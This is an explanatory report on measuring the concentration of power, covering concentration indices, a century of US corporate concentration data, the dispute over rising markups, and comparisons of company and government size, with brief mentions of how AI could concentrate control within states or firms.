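# Is power becoming more concentrated or more widely spread among companies, governments and militaries?

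## What does concentration of power mean, and how is it measured?

Power, in the social sciences, is the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. To study how it is distributed, economists measure the market share of the largest companies, political scientists compare states and examine who rules within them, and military analysts count weapons, soldiers and budgets. All three groups now also study AI, which could concentrate power or spread it. Few organisations have the specialised chips and money needed to develop the most capable AI systems, but a finished system can reach a great many users cheaply. Any conclusion about whether power is becoming more concentrated depends on the choice of measures as well as on the facts.

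Concentration is the extent to which a few actors hold most of a resource. Diffusion is the spread of a resource or capability to more actors, and it can happen while concentration stays high. If ten small producers enter a market of five large ones and take 1 per cent of sales between them, production has diffused from five companies to fifteen, but the original five still make 99 per cent of sales.

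### Resources, influence and outcomes

Most modern definitions of power go back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it as the chance of carrying out one's will within a social relationship despite resistance. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl gave a more formal version, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Both definitions treat power as a relation between actors, which is hard to measure because national statistics do not record such relations directly.

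*Three approaches to the measurement of power in international relations* (1976) groups ways of measuring power by what the researcher observes. The first is to count the resources an actor controls, such as money, soldiers or oil. The second is to look at influence, meaning control over other actors, and ask whose behaviour the actor can change. The third is to look at control over events and outcomes and ask whether things turn out as the actor wants, including when it achieves this jointly with others. The article favours measuring control over outcomes because this accounts for collective action. No member of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, could afford to raise the price of crude alone, but the members could do it together, and a measure of which actors can pressure which others would miss that.

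Nearly all the data are about resources. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, explains why the alternatives, outcomes and influence, are hard to use. Outcomes show who was powerful in a past contest, which is less useful than knowing who is powerful now. They can also mislead about the past. The United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, but few people conclude that it was the less powerful side. Influence is even harder to measure, because it requires an estimate of what one actor would have done if another had left it alone. Resources are easier because analysts can count them every year, in roughly the same way for every actor.

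These convenient measures can misrepresent power. Spending, probably the most common proxy for military power, is an input, and Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corruption in procurement all raise it without adding any capability. Gross domestic product can also mislead. When Nigeria revised the basis of its national accounts in 2014, its measured GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight, but the revision did not make the country more powerful. In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, Ray and Singer (1973) were careful to call what they measured "power potential". Most figures in this field should be read the same way, including the composite index of national capability that political scientists use to rank states.

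### Three separate questions

Even with resources as the yardstick, "is power becoming more concentrated?" can mean three things:

- How unequal are actors of one kind, for example firms compared with other firms, or states with other states?
- Is one kind of actor gaining on another, for example companies on governments?
- How many people decide, inside each company, government or army, what it does with its resources?

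Concentration among states or companies can change independently of concentration within them. Suppose that the navies of three rival states become more equal in size while, in each state, a parliament gives way to a single ruler. Naval power is then less concentrated among the states, but far fewer people control it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, describes how AI could concentrate control within a state or company. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could challenge them, and company leaders have depended on boards and executives. A leader with loyal AI systems might be able to do without these people's support, a condition Stead and Hobbs call "unitary leadership". This is a conjecture about future systems, but if it came true, no statistic on the shares of states or firms would show it.

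Different kinds of actor are also hard to compare because there is no common unit of power. Kitchen argues that no standard exists for weighing one type of power resource against another, and that adding resources together works best in economic, financial and technological matters, where most things have a price. A company's revenue can be compared with a government's, but the government can also pass laws that bind the company, and the value of that power can't be expressed in money. The standard formulas therefore apply only to actors of one kind, and they measure only how unequal those actors are.

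### The formulas

Let $s_i$ be the percentage share of a resource that actor $i$ holds, with the actors ranked from largest to smallest. The simplest measure is the concentration ratio, the combined share of the largest $k$ actors:

$$CR_k = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k$$

Ray and Singer note that economists usually set $k$ at 4, 8 or 20. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the largest firms divide their combined share. Two firms with 40 per cent each and two firms with 79 and 1 per cent both give a top-two ratio of 80 per cent.

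The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses the shares of all $N$ actors and squares them, so that large actors count for much more than small ones:

$$HHI = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) runs from near 0, for many small actors, to 10,000 for a single one. The US Justice Department, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which produce an HHI of 2,600. In merger cases, the department regards a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a change of more than 100 points as significant. These thresholds do not carry over to states. Three equal great powers would have an HHI of 3,333, but it would be odd to call that extreme concentration.

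An HHI of 2,600 means little to most readers, so researchers often convert it into an effective number of actors:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{HHI}$$

A group of $N$ equal actors always has an HHI of 10,000 divided by $N$, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized actors that would be just as concentrated. In 1967, the economists Hall and Tideman proposed that any measure of industrial concentration should fall by half if every firm splits into two equal halves. The conversion relies on this property, which the HHI has, so such a split doubles the effective number of actors.

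Political scientists had a different problem. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey wanted to know whether the concentration of power among the major powers affected how much war those powers fought between 1816 and 1965. Over that period the number of major powers varied between five and eight. The lowest value the HHI can take is 2,000 with five states and 1,250 with eight, so the index could change simply because a state joined or left the club. Ray and Singer's solution, with $p_i$ as the share written as a fraction (0.5 for 50 per cent), was this index:

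$$CON = \sqrt{\frac{\sum p_i^2 - 1/N}{1 - 1/N}}$$

CON is the standard deviation of the states' shares, $p_i$, divided by the largest standard deviation possible among $N$ states. The variance of the shares is $(\sum p_i^2 - 1/N)/N$. It is largest when one state holds everything, so that $\sum p_i^2 = 1$ and the variance is $(1 - 1/N)/N$. Dividing the first variance by the second and taking the square root gives $\text{CON} = \sqrt{(\sum p_i^2 - 1/N)/(1 - 1/N)}$. CON is 0 when all states hold equal shares and 1 when one state holds everything, whatever the number of states.

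### An invented example, and what happens when the boundary moves

If three states, A, B and C, have 50, 30 and 20 warships, their shares of the total are 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and the two largest together hold 80 per cent. The HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and the effective number of navies is 10,000 / 3,800, or about 2.6. With the shares written as fractions, their squares add up to 0.38, so CON is the square root of (0.38 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.26.

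Now keep every one of these ships where it is and change only who belongs to the group.

| Group | Shares (%) | Top two (%) | HHI | Effective number | CON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 50, 30, 20 | 80 | 3,800 | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| Add two states with no warships | 50, 30, 20, 0, 0 | 80 | 3,800 | 2.6 | 0.47 |
| Add two states with 50 warships each | 25, 25, 25, 15, 10 | 50 | 2,200 | 4.5 | 0.16 |
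| Count B and C as one alliance | 50, 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the alliance row, the naval balance has become more concentrated by the HHI, because there are now two actors instead of three. By CON, concentration has fallen to zero, because the two actors are equal. Both results are correct, because the HHI measures how few actors there are, while CON measures how unequal they are.

The row with two states that own no ships shows a less obvious weakness, because CON nearly doubles although no state has gained or lost anything. Ray and Singer defend this behaviour by arguing that a smaller fraction of the members now holds the same power. That seems reasonable if the newcomers were always part of the system but had not been counted, and less so if they are newly independent colonies. Taagepera and Ray (1977), in *A Generalized Index of Concentration*, leave open whether Austria between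 1939 and 1944 was a state with zero power or no state at all, and whether a count of carmakers should include a workshop that builds five cars a year. They warn that the results differ considerably depending on the choice, so a rise in CON is hard to interpret without knowing whether $N$ has changed.

Real events can also change the boundaries of the system being measured. Taagepera and Ray imagine two isolated continents, on each of which one country holds all the power. CON is 1 on both. When the continents come into contact and form a single system, CON drops because the system has two dominant countries. If each continent has five countries, it drops to 0.67. The Gini index, the usual measure of income inequality, stays the same because the same fraction of countries still holds all the power.

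The same problem arises with companies, where people dispute what counts as the market. According to an economics textbook from Open Textbooks, the value of the HHI depends on that definition. For states, the usual choice is between all countries and the great powers alone. The forecasting model International Futures (IFs) calculates CON for the great powers only. This suits the study of rivalry among them, but it would miss a general rise of middle-sized countries. The choice matters just as much in the formulas' other common uses, such as measuring the concentration of arms spending and of the computing power behind AI.

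### From shares to power

All of these measures use shares, and a share can fall while the absolute amount behind it grows. Suppose that over ten years A's navy grows from 50 ships to 90, B's from 30 to 65 and C's from 20 to 45. A's share falls from 50 to 45 per cent and the HHI from 3,800 to about 3,590, so naval power looks slightly less concentrated. Yet A has almost twice as many ships as before, and its lead over B has grown from 20 ships to 25. A small coastal state with no navy would probably not see A as weaker. Which figure matters depends on what gives an advantage in a particular domain, which may be rank, the size of the gap or the distance from the technological frontier. Kitchen advises analysts to settle this before choosing a statistic.

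Access also differs from intensive use. Suppose 100 firms subscribe to the same AI system, but ten of them account for 90 per cent of its use, split equally among them, and the other ninety split the rest equally. The effective number of users is 100 if measured by access but only about 12 if measured by use. Even equal use need not bring equal gains. Stead and Hobbs distinguish unequal access to AI from unequal advantage from it. In one of their cases, a developer makes its systems widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit. Adoption statistics would then show that AI had spread successfully, even though profit statistics would show concentration.

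The largest gap is between holding a resource and being able to use it against opposition. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, examined what he called "the paradox of unrealized power", the frequent failure of apparently strong states to get their way against weak ones. He thought it more likely that the analyst had misjudged which resources mattered than that the state had lacked skill or will, a common explanation. On his account, the state had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker." Nuclear-armed bombers, for example, may deter an attack on the homeland but be useless for recovering a captured ship at short notice. Political resources are also harder to exchange than economic ones. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, but a state cannot trade its nuclear deterrent for the leadership of the developing world. So a claim about power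 needs to specify who is trying to get whom to do what.

Counts of resources still have some value under Baldwin's argument. He accepts that some resources, including money and information, are useful in more situations than others, and a state with no ships will not win a naval battle through better strategy. But his argument limits what we can conclude from a trend in shares of resources. Opponents also adapt, and Kitchen gives the example of the American position in global payments, a form of concentration that comes more from being at the centre of a network than from owning a large stock of anything. The United States has used that position to impose highly coercive sanctions, which have given others a reason to erode it and led to calls for alternative payment systems and reserve currencies.

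### A proposed index for AI

In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) try to measure more than resources. They argue that existing AI indices, which cover matters such as technical progress, government readiness and economic effects, don't track how power shifts between the groups that build, regulate, study and live with AI. They start with four such groups: the technology sector, governments, academia and civil society. For each group A and each other group B, they propose to record A's resources (its bases of power), the means by which A can use them, which of B's behaviours A can affect (the scope), how much A changes the probability of each response by B, and the costs to both sides. For example, a technology company with money and computing power (bases) might fund research (means) and so affect a university's choice of research topics (scope).

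The index does not exist yet. Kim and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and recommend that a panel of experts choose the indicators through the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views after each one. The design addresses two gaps by comparing different kinds of actor and treating power as a relation. Its weak point is likely to be the degree of influence, which requires an estimate of what B would have done without A. Earlier researchers went back to counting resources because this was so hard to estimate, and expert judgement may be the only way to do it. Kim and colleagues also rely on resources in their initial assessment of the trend. They infer that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups from cheaper hardware, rising private investment and the wide availability of capable models. Cheaper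 hardware and widely available models could just as well be evidence that power is spreading.

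## Do the largest companies hold more of the economy than before, and why?

Large companies in the United States own a much bigger share of corporate assets, and make a bigger share of sales, than they did a century ago. Few economists dispute this, but they disagree about whether customers have fewer sellers to choose from as a result, because a company can also grow by entering new markets. They also disagree about the cause. Large companies may have grown because they produce more cheaply than their rivals, or because they face less competition than they once did.

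### A century of tax records

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used old publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, to build the longest series. Since 1918 the IRS has published yearly tables that group corporations by size and give the number of firms in each group and financial totals such as their assets, sales or net income. Individual tax returns are confidential, so the economists had to estimate the top 1 per cent's share from these group totals.

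For each boundary between classes, the tables give the number of firms above it and the average size of those firms. Kwon and colleagues divided that average by the boundary. If firms with more than $100 million in assets own $300 million on average, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio means the largest firms are further ahead of the rest. They then fitted a smooth curve through the ratios and used it to estimate the share held by any top fraction of firms. Economists use the same technique to estimate top household incomes. As a check, they added up the highest classes until they had counted 1 per cent of all firms, and the results had a correlation above 0.99 with the estimates from the curve. They could not calculate the HHI, because it requires the size of every firm.

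Between 1931 and 2018, the top 1 per cent of corporations increased their share of corporate assets from 70 to 97 per cent, and the top 0.1 per cent increased theirs from 47 to 88 per cent. The sales data start in 1959, when the top 1 per cent had 60 per cent of sales, and by 2018 they had 80 per cent. Most of the share they gained came from medium-sized firms, because the bottom half of corporations never held much.

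The top 1 per cent's share in these figures can rise even if no large firm has grown, because the top 1 per cent takes in more firms when thousands of tiny companies register. The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1 per cent grew from about 4,600 firms to about 58,000. Kwon and colleagues tested for this by measuring the top 1 per cent against the top 10 per cent, a ratio that tiny firms should barely affect, and by following a fixed number of firms (500 in manufacturing, 5,000 in services and in trade). Both methods gave similar trends. Older sources also show the 100 largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing assets rising from around 20 per cent in 1909 to over 50 per cent by the 1970s.

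So a fairly broad group of large companies does seem to hold more of the economy than before. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of a few giants, such as the 20 largest firms in the whole economy, tend to find weaker trends.

The timing differed between industries:

| Average share of assets held by the top 1% of corporations (%) | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
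| All corporations | 72 | 74 | 85 | 93 | 97 |
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
| Mining | 54 | 59 | 78 | 89 | 93 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |
| Agriculture | 33 | 36 | 31 | 41 | 47 |

Manufacturing and mining became more concentrated mainly before the 1970s, and services and trade mainly afterwards. Developments since 1980, such as the internet or a change in competition policy, can therefore explain only part of the trend. The industry figures for the 2010s end in 2013, when the IRS stopped publishing them for privacy reasons.

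Large firms' share of jobs has grown much less than their share of assets. The top 1 per cent of US firms by employment had 55 per cent of jobs in 1979 and around 60 per cent in the 2010s. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, found a similar contrast across ten market economies in Asia, Europe, North America and Oceania. The concentration of sales, net income and equity capital generally rose over the past century, while the concentration of employment was stable in most cases. According to *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the top 1 per cent's share of French jobs fell from near 65 per cent around 1970 to about 55 per cent in 2020. In Switzerland it rose from near 40 per cent in the 1930s to about 47 per cent.

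### Where does a market end?

These figures describe who produces, not how many sellers a customer can choose between. National and local concentration can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten towns each have one independent shop, all with equal sales. Each shop is a local monopoly, so the HHI in every town is 10,000, but nationally there are ten equal firms and the HHI is 1,000. If a chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales, the local HHI falls to 5,000 while the national HHI rises to 2,750. Shoppers in each town now have two shops to choose between instead of one, although a single company makes half of all sales nationally.

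*Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) argues that between 1990 and 2014 national concentration rose in all the major US sectors it studied, while average concentration within metropolitan areas, counties and ZIP codes fell, fastest in the smallest areas. The paper uses the National Establishment Time Series, a commercial database of sales and employment at individual business sites. Industries with falling local concentration accounted for 78 per cent of employment. When Walmart opened a store, the HHI in that ZIP code dropped by the equivalent of 1,500 points. Some local shops closed, but the number of establishments rose by about three for every four Walmart openings, and the increase lasted at least seven years.

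Other economists have questioned the database and the result. Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues reply that the geographic distribution of employment in their data closely matches the census, and that the match is stable over time. They also get the same result when they exclude very small businesses. But a 2021 study by Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo found that retail concentration rose both locally and nationally through 2012.

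Two features of the method may also exaggerate the decline in local concentration. First, it defines markets very narrowly. There are some 6 million combinations of industry and ZIP code for at most 19 million business sites, so the average market has at most about three sellers, and a market with only one can't become more concentrated. Most Walmart branches are classified as discount department stores, so if Walmart drives a hardware shop out of business, the measured concentration of Walmart's own industry doesn't change. Second, the averages weight each market by its employment at the end of the period, which gives more influence to places that grew and probably attracted new sellers. The finding that chains often add local competition seems solid, but the size of the average decline is much less certain.

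Imports make a similar difference in manufacturing. In *U.S. Market Concentration and Import Competition*, Amiti and Heise used confidential census records to count foreign firms' sales in the United States as well as those of domestic producers. The usual measure of concentration, which leaves out imports and includes exports, rose between 1992 and 2012. Over the same period, the largest firms' share of all manufactured goods sold in the United States, including imports, was flat.

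Liberty Street Economics' *Has Market Concentration in U.S. Manufacturing Increased?* (2024) summarises the same researchers' estimates of how imports produced this pattern. Imports rose from 10 to 20 per cent of domestic sales over the period. In the average industry, an increase of that size cut the number of domestic firms by 23 per cent and raised production concentration by 2.1 percentage points, because small and inefficient producers lost more than large ones. Among the 20 largest sellers, domestic firms lost 3.4 points of market share and foreign firms gained 3.8, so concentration in the whole market, including imports, hardly changed.

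Measured concentration also depends on how products are defined. The census groups goods by how firms make them, which puts soda cans together with paint cans and leaves glass soda bottles in another industry. *Concentration in Product Markets* (Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, 2023) instead uses a yearly survey of the brands that about 25,000 American consumers buy. It matches brands to their corporate owners and follows 336 products and services from 1994 to 2019. The median HHI fell from 2,362 to 2,045 over that period.

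However, concentration in these markets fell from a high level, and the median HHI in 2019 was still above the Justice Department's threshold of 1,800. Average HHIs for census industries are much lower, between about 85 and 950, because those industries mix products that don't compete with each other. But the survey leaves out most goods that businesses sell to other businesses, and it relies on what people report buying.

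When Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang grouped the products they studied into 19 broad sectors, concentration rose instead of falling. NBER's *Market Concentration Has Declined from the Consumer Perspective* suggests this may be because it has become cheaper for firms to enter markets close to their own. A soup company that starts selling sauces becomes larger within the food sector, but it also gives sauce makers a new rival. New brands also increased competition in some markets. In 1999 Gorilla Glue began to challenge two established brands that had the same owner, and by 2019 it had over 30 per cent of the glue market. In car rental, however, concentration increased, and the HHI rose from 1,937 to 3,677.

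These results are compatible with the tax records, because large firms can own more of the economy while facing more rivals in each market. A company's power to raise prices depends on buyers' alternatives, but its power to fund research, buy other companies or survive a long lawsuit depends more on its total resources, and large firms now hold a greater share of those.

### Market value is not output

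A company's share of stock-market value can differ greatly from its share of the economy. The large weight of a few technology companies in American stock-market indices is therefore not proof that the economy is more concentrated, though commentators often cite it as such. A company's market value is what investors would pay today for its future profits, and it can double in a year without any increase in sales. Suppose two companies each have sales of $100 billion, but one earns $5 billion and the other $30 billion. If investors pay 20 times earnings for both, the more profitable company has half of their combined sales but 86 per cent of their combined value. A company's profits may also come from customers anywhere in the world, not only from the American economy.

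Stock-market data also exclude private companies. Kwon and colleagues report that in 2018 around 60 private American companies had larger sales than the company ranked 500th by sales in Compustat, the standard database of listed companies' accounts. An index can therefore become more or less concentrated when a large firm lists its shares. Market value is still relevant to power, because a highly valued company can use its own shares to pay for acquisitions and staff.

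### Scale, superstars and market power

The simplest explanation for the growth of large firms is economies of scale. Software, research and a distribution network cost much the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million, so a large firm can spread these fixed costs over more sales. The working paper behind the century of tax data tested this idea, but the published article does not include those tests. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, reports that an industry's concentration tended to rise along with its spending on research and information technology, and that concentration was also higher where fixed operating costs were higher.

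In 2020, David Autor and four co-authors developed a related account in which competition, at least at first, raises concentration by moving customers to the most productive "superstar" firms. This can happen because technology increases these firms' lead or because buyers find it easier to compare sellers. Superstar firms have lower costs, so at a given price they earn larger margins and spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. As sales move to them, labour's share of national income falls even if no individual firm changes its behaviour. Autor and colleagues found that top firms were producing more with proportionally fewer workers, which is consistent with sales being more concentrated than jobs.

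According to the market-power account, concentration rises or persists because competition has weakened. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) estimated in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* that the average markup of US firms, the percentage by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit, rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent. The median markup did not change. The increase came from firms with very high markups and from a shift of sales towards them.

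Thomas Philippon of New York University gives a more political explanation in *The Great Reversal*, which Eeckhout (2020) praises in a review for its wealth of facts on market power. Oxford Analytica's *More concentration, less dynamism may dampen US growth* reports the New York University economists' argument that high entry costs protect established American firms, and that weaker competition policy and business lobbying help explain those barriers. Their main evidence is a comparison with Europe, where they found no similar rise in concentration or profits. Because European firms use the same technologies, the economists conclude that technology alone could not have caused the American rise.

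### How economists estimate a markup

Companies publish their sales and costs, but no company publishes its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. De Loecker and colleagues infer it from the behaviour of a firm that minimises its costs. Let $P$ be the price of the product, $Q$ the quantity produced, $MC$ the marginal cost, $V$ the quantity of an input that the firm can adjust freely, and $w$ the price of that input. The firm buys more of the input until the last unit of it costs exactly as much as the extra output is worth at marginal cost:

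$$w = MC \times \frac{\partial Q}{\partial V}$$

Multiplying both sides by $V$ and dividing by revenue, $PQ$, gives

$$\frac{wV}{PQ} = \frac{MC}{P} \times \theta, \qquad \text{where } \theta = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial V} \times \frac{V}{Q}$$

The term $\theta$ is the output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1 per cent more of the input. Rearranging gives the markup, $\mu$, as the ratio of price to marginal cost:

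$$\mu = \frac{P}{MC} = \theta \times \frac{PQ}{wV}$$

In practice there are four steps:

1. Take each listed company's sales and its "cost of goods sold", an accounting item that covers the direct costs of production, and treat the latter as the adjustable input.
2. Estimate $\theta$ statistically for each broad sector and year, from the way output varies with inputs across firms.
3. Multiply $\theta$ by the ratio of sales to cost of goods sold.
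4. Average the results, giving firms with larger sales more weight.

A company with sales of $100 million, cost of goods sold of $70 million and an elasticity of 0.85 has a markup of 0.85 × 100 / 70, or about 1.21, so its price is about 21 per cent above marginal cost. If cost of goods sold falls to $53 million, the markup rises to about 1.60.

This method can give wrong estimates. A firm might spend less on materials and more on software, research and marketing, which accountants often record as "selling, general and administrative expenses" rather than cost of goods sold. Its cost of goods sold then falls and its estimated markup rises, unless the estimate of $\theta$ falls to match. The method also uses one elasticity for all the firms in a sector, so it will give the wrong markup for a firm whose technology differs from the others'.

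### The dispute over the data

The most damaging criticism concerns the sample of companies. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications: Comment*, reran the original code and found that it dropped 27 per cent of the available observations under two rules that the original article does not state. The rule with the greater effect removed every company that did not report selling, general and administrative expenses separately. The formula doesn't need that item. US accounting rules don't require companies to list it, and firms such as Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS have not consistently done so. Companies without the item tended to have lower markups, and the gap widened over time, so leaving them out made the average rise faster.

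With those companies put back in, the average markup still ended at a similar level in 2016, but it rose more slowly until 2008 and then jumped. Nearly all the increase came from finance and insurance. Compustat counts a bank's interest income as sales but usually leaves its interest payments out of cost of goods sold, which makes the formula unreliable for banks. The estimated markup of Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, rose from 267 per cent in 2011 to 2,130 per cent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just below 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

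De Loecker and colleagues have replied, blaming outliers in a single industry, pharmaceuticals. A Japanese blog post by himaginary (2025), *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, quotes the abstract of their reply. Some small drug companies report costs but almost no sales, and De Loecker and colleagues argue that these firms distort the estimated elasticity for a much larger manufacturing sector and, through it, the average for the economy. They add that their original results hold under different sample restrictions.

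Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu answer that they found the same pattern after removing the pharmaceutical industry entirely. They say the reply restores the original result only by excluding that industry's low-markup observations. This seems to refute the objection as quoted, because companies that are not in the data can't drive the result. But their analysis doesn't show that true markups have barely moved, because it applies the same formula, with the same weaknesses, to a fuller set of companies.

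Two of the original findings hold in the fuller sample. Sales moved from low-markup to high-markup firms, and the highest markups rose, although the rise among the top tenth was about half as large as originally found. De Loecker and colleagues attributed about a third of the overall increase to firms raising their own markups and the rest to sales shifting between firms. But in the fuller sample without finance, the average firm's own markup fell.

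### Efficiency or market power?

That last result helps us tell the two accounts apart. If competition had weakened across the economy, existing firms should have been able to raise their margins. If superstar firms were taking over, margins at a typical firm should have stayed flat or fallen while customers moved to firms that already had high margins. The fuller sample fits the superstar account better, but that finding is only as reliable as the markup formula.

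Profits offer a partial check on the markups. Syverson, in *Panel on Changing Market Structure and Implications for Monetary Policy*, points out that markups, economies of scale and profits have to be consistent with each other. If $\nu$ is the ratio of average cost to marginal cost, which is higher when economies of scale are stronger, pure profit as a share of revenue is

$$1 - \frac{\nu}{\mu}$$

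With no economies of scale, $\nu$ is 1, and a rise in the markup from 1.21 to 1.61 would take pure profit from 17 to 38 per cent of revenue. De Loecker and colleagues find that average profit rates rose, but in the tax records, net income as a share of sales has increased only slightly since the 1980s and has no persistent trend over the century. Unlike pure profit, net income includes the normal return on the owners' capital, but a 21-point rise in pure profit should still be visible in it. So either the markup estimates are too high or $\nu$ rose by up to a third, in which case most of the extra margin went to cover fixed costs. Syverson doubts that growing economies of scale can explain the whole gap.

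The evidence on investment also fits poorly with the scale explanation. If companies faced ever larger fixed costs, they should be investing more, but *The Market Power Story* (2017), a blog post on this literature, cites estimates by the economist Simcha Barkai that corporate investment fell while profits rose. Spending on software, brands and know-how might explain part of the discrepancy, because much of it does not appear in the accounts as investment.

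Output also helps distinguish market power from efficiency as an explanation for rising concentration, because a firm with market power normally sells less at a higher price, while a more efficient firm sells more. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, real output (adjusted for price changes) grew faster in industries where concentration rose more. This favours the efficiency explanation, but it is a correlation, and growing demand could have attracted both investment and large firms to the same industries.

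The evidence on competition policy is weaker. The same working paper found no significant relationship between concentration and either the number of antitrust cases the Justice Department brought or the budget of its antitrust division. But a low number of cases can mean either that the government is lax or that companies are obeying the law, so a real change in policy probably wouldn't show up in these counts.

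Philippon's comparison with Europe would be a better test if economists agreed on the facts. Ma and colleagues found that large firms have become more dominant in Europe too, which undermines the claim that the trend is unique to the United States. However, they measured the largest firms' share over a century, while Philippon's argument is about recent decades. Europe could have shared the long rise and still kept its markets more open since about 2000. To settle this, researchers would need to compare the same narrow product markets in Europe and the United States over the same years.

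A company can charge a high markup because its product is better or cheaper to make, or because buyers have no close substitute. *Product Differentiation and Oligopoly* (Pellegrino, 2025) separates these two causes for each firm by splitting its markup into a part that reflects its quality-adjusted productivity and a part that reflects its position among competing products. The estimates cover the United States from 1995 to 2021, but they depend on a model of how firms compete.

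In *Trends in Competition in the United States*, Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026) reviewed the research on concentration, markups and mergers and concluded that it does not show a widespread decline in competition. They think many of the trends probably reflect competition at work. Writers at The Sling, an anti-monopoly publication, accuse them of dismissing a growing body of research and people's everyday experience of consolidation. Shapiro and Yurukoglu's case seems more convincing for the economy as a whole, mainly because the strongest evidence against it has not held up well. Their conclusion is compatible with serious problems in particular markets, such as car rental.

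It also concerns competition for customers, which is only one constraint on a large company. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, firms that grew through economies of scale may later use their size to benefit themselves at society's expense. Even a company that won its customers fairly can spend its earnings outside the market they came from.

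## Have companies gained power relative to governments?

Rankings that compare companies with countries exaggerate the size of companies, and size is a poor guide to whether a company or a government can compel the other. The best-known evidence that companies have overtaken governments is one such ranking from 2000. Sarah Anderson and John Cavanagh of the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, ranked companies by sales and countries by gross domestic product (GDP) in a single list, and 51 of the top 100 entries were companies. Campaigners have published similar lists ever since, some using government revenue instead of GDP.

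### Sales, value added and budgets

GDP is the sum of value added, which is the value of each producer's output minus what it paid other firms for inputs. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a mill for $20 million, the mill sells flour to a bakery for $50 million, and the bakery sells bread to the public for $90 million. Total sales are $160 million, which counts the wheat three times. If the farmer buys no inputs, value added is 20 + 30 + 40 = $90 million, the price of the bread, and this is the amount that enters GDP. A ranking that compares company sales with GDP would place the bakery level with a country whose GDP is $90 million, although the bakery adds only $40 million. If the bakery then bought the mill, its value added would rise to $70 million, but its rank would not change because its sales would still be $90 million.

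Retailers look much smaller when measured by value added instead of revenue. Walmart's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $681 billion, slightly more than the GDP of Belgium. It spent about $512 billion of that on the goods it sold and on getting them to its shops. The remaining $169 billion is a rough and probably high estimate of its value added, and is closer to the GDP of Morocco.

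UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, redid the ranking in 2002 using estimates of value added. By this measure, companies held 29 of the top 100 places in 2000, up from 24 in 1990. The largest, ExxonMobil, ranked 45th, with an output similar to that of Chile or Pakistan. The 100 largest multinationals raised their share of world GDP from 3.5 to 4.3 per cent over the decade, so they were growing somewhat faster than the world economy. A few dozen companies were as large as medium-sized national economies, but none was close to the size of a major state.

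Comparing a company's revenue with a government's has a different problem, because neither can freely spend most of what it receives. A company with $100 billion in sales and $90 billion in costs has $10 billion to redirect. A government that collects $100 billion in taxes has usually promised most of it to pensioners, employees and lenders, though it can also raise taxes. Comparing a company's valuation with a country's GDP is worse, because it sets expected future profits against a single year's output. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) makes this comparison, noting that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries.

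### Government spending, taxes and research

Governments spend a much larger share of GDP than they did in the 19th century. The economists Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht estimated that public spending in industrial countries averaged about 11 per cent of GDP around 1870, 28 per cent in 1960 and 46 per cent in 1996. The average for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was about 43 per cent in 2023. The two groups of countries differ, but the figures suggest that the share stopped rising some time ago and has not fallen much since.

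The growth in public spending is the strongest evidence against the idea that companies have displaced the state, but it is an imperfect measure of state power. Most of the growth since 1960 came from pensions, health care and other social programmes. Paying for these gives a government great influence over household incomes, but not necessarily over technology companies. Public spending also includes payments to private suppliers, so a state that outsources its computing looks as large as one that runs its own.

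The evidence from taxes on profits is more mixed. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman found that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018. They also estimated that multinationals moved 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. To make this estimate, they compared firms' profits with the wages they pay. In havens such as Ireland, foreign-owned firms report far more profit per dollar of wages than local firms do, and the economists treat most of the excess as profit earned elsewhere. Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson disputed the scale of this shifting in 2020, arguing that some estimates from American data count the same income more than once.

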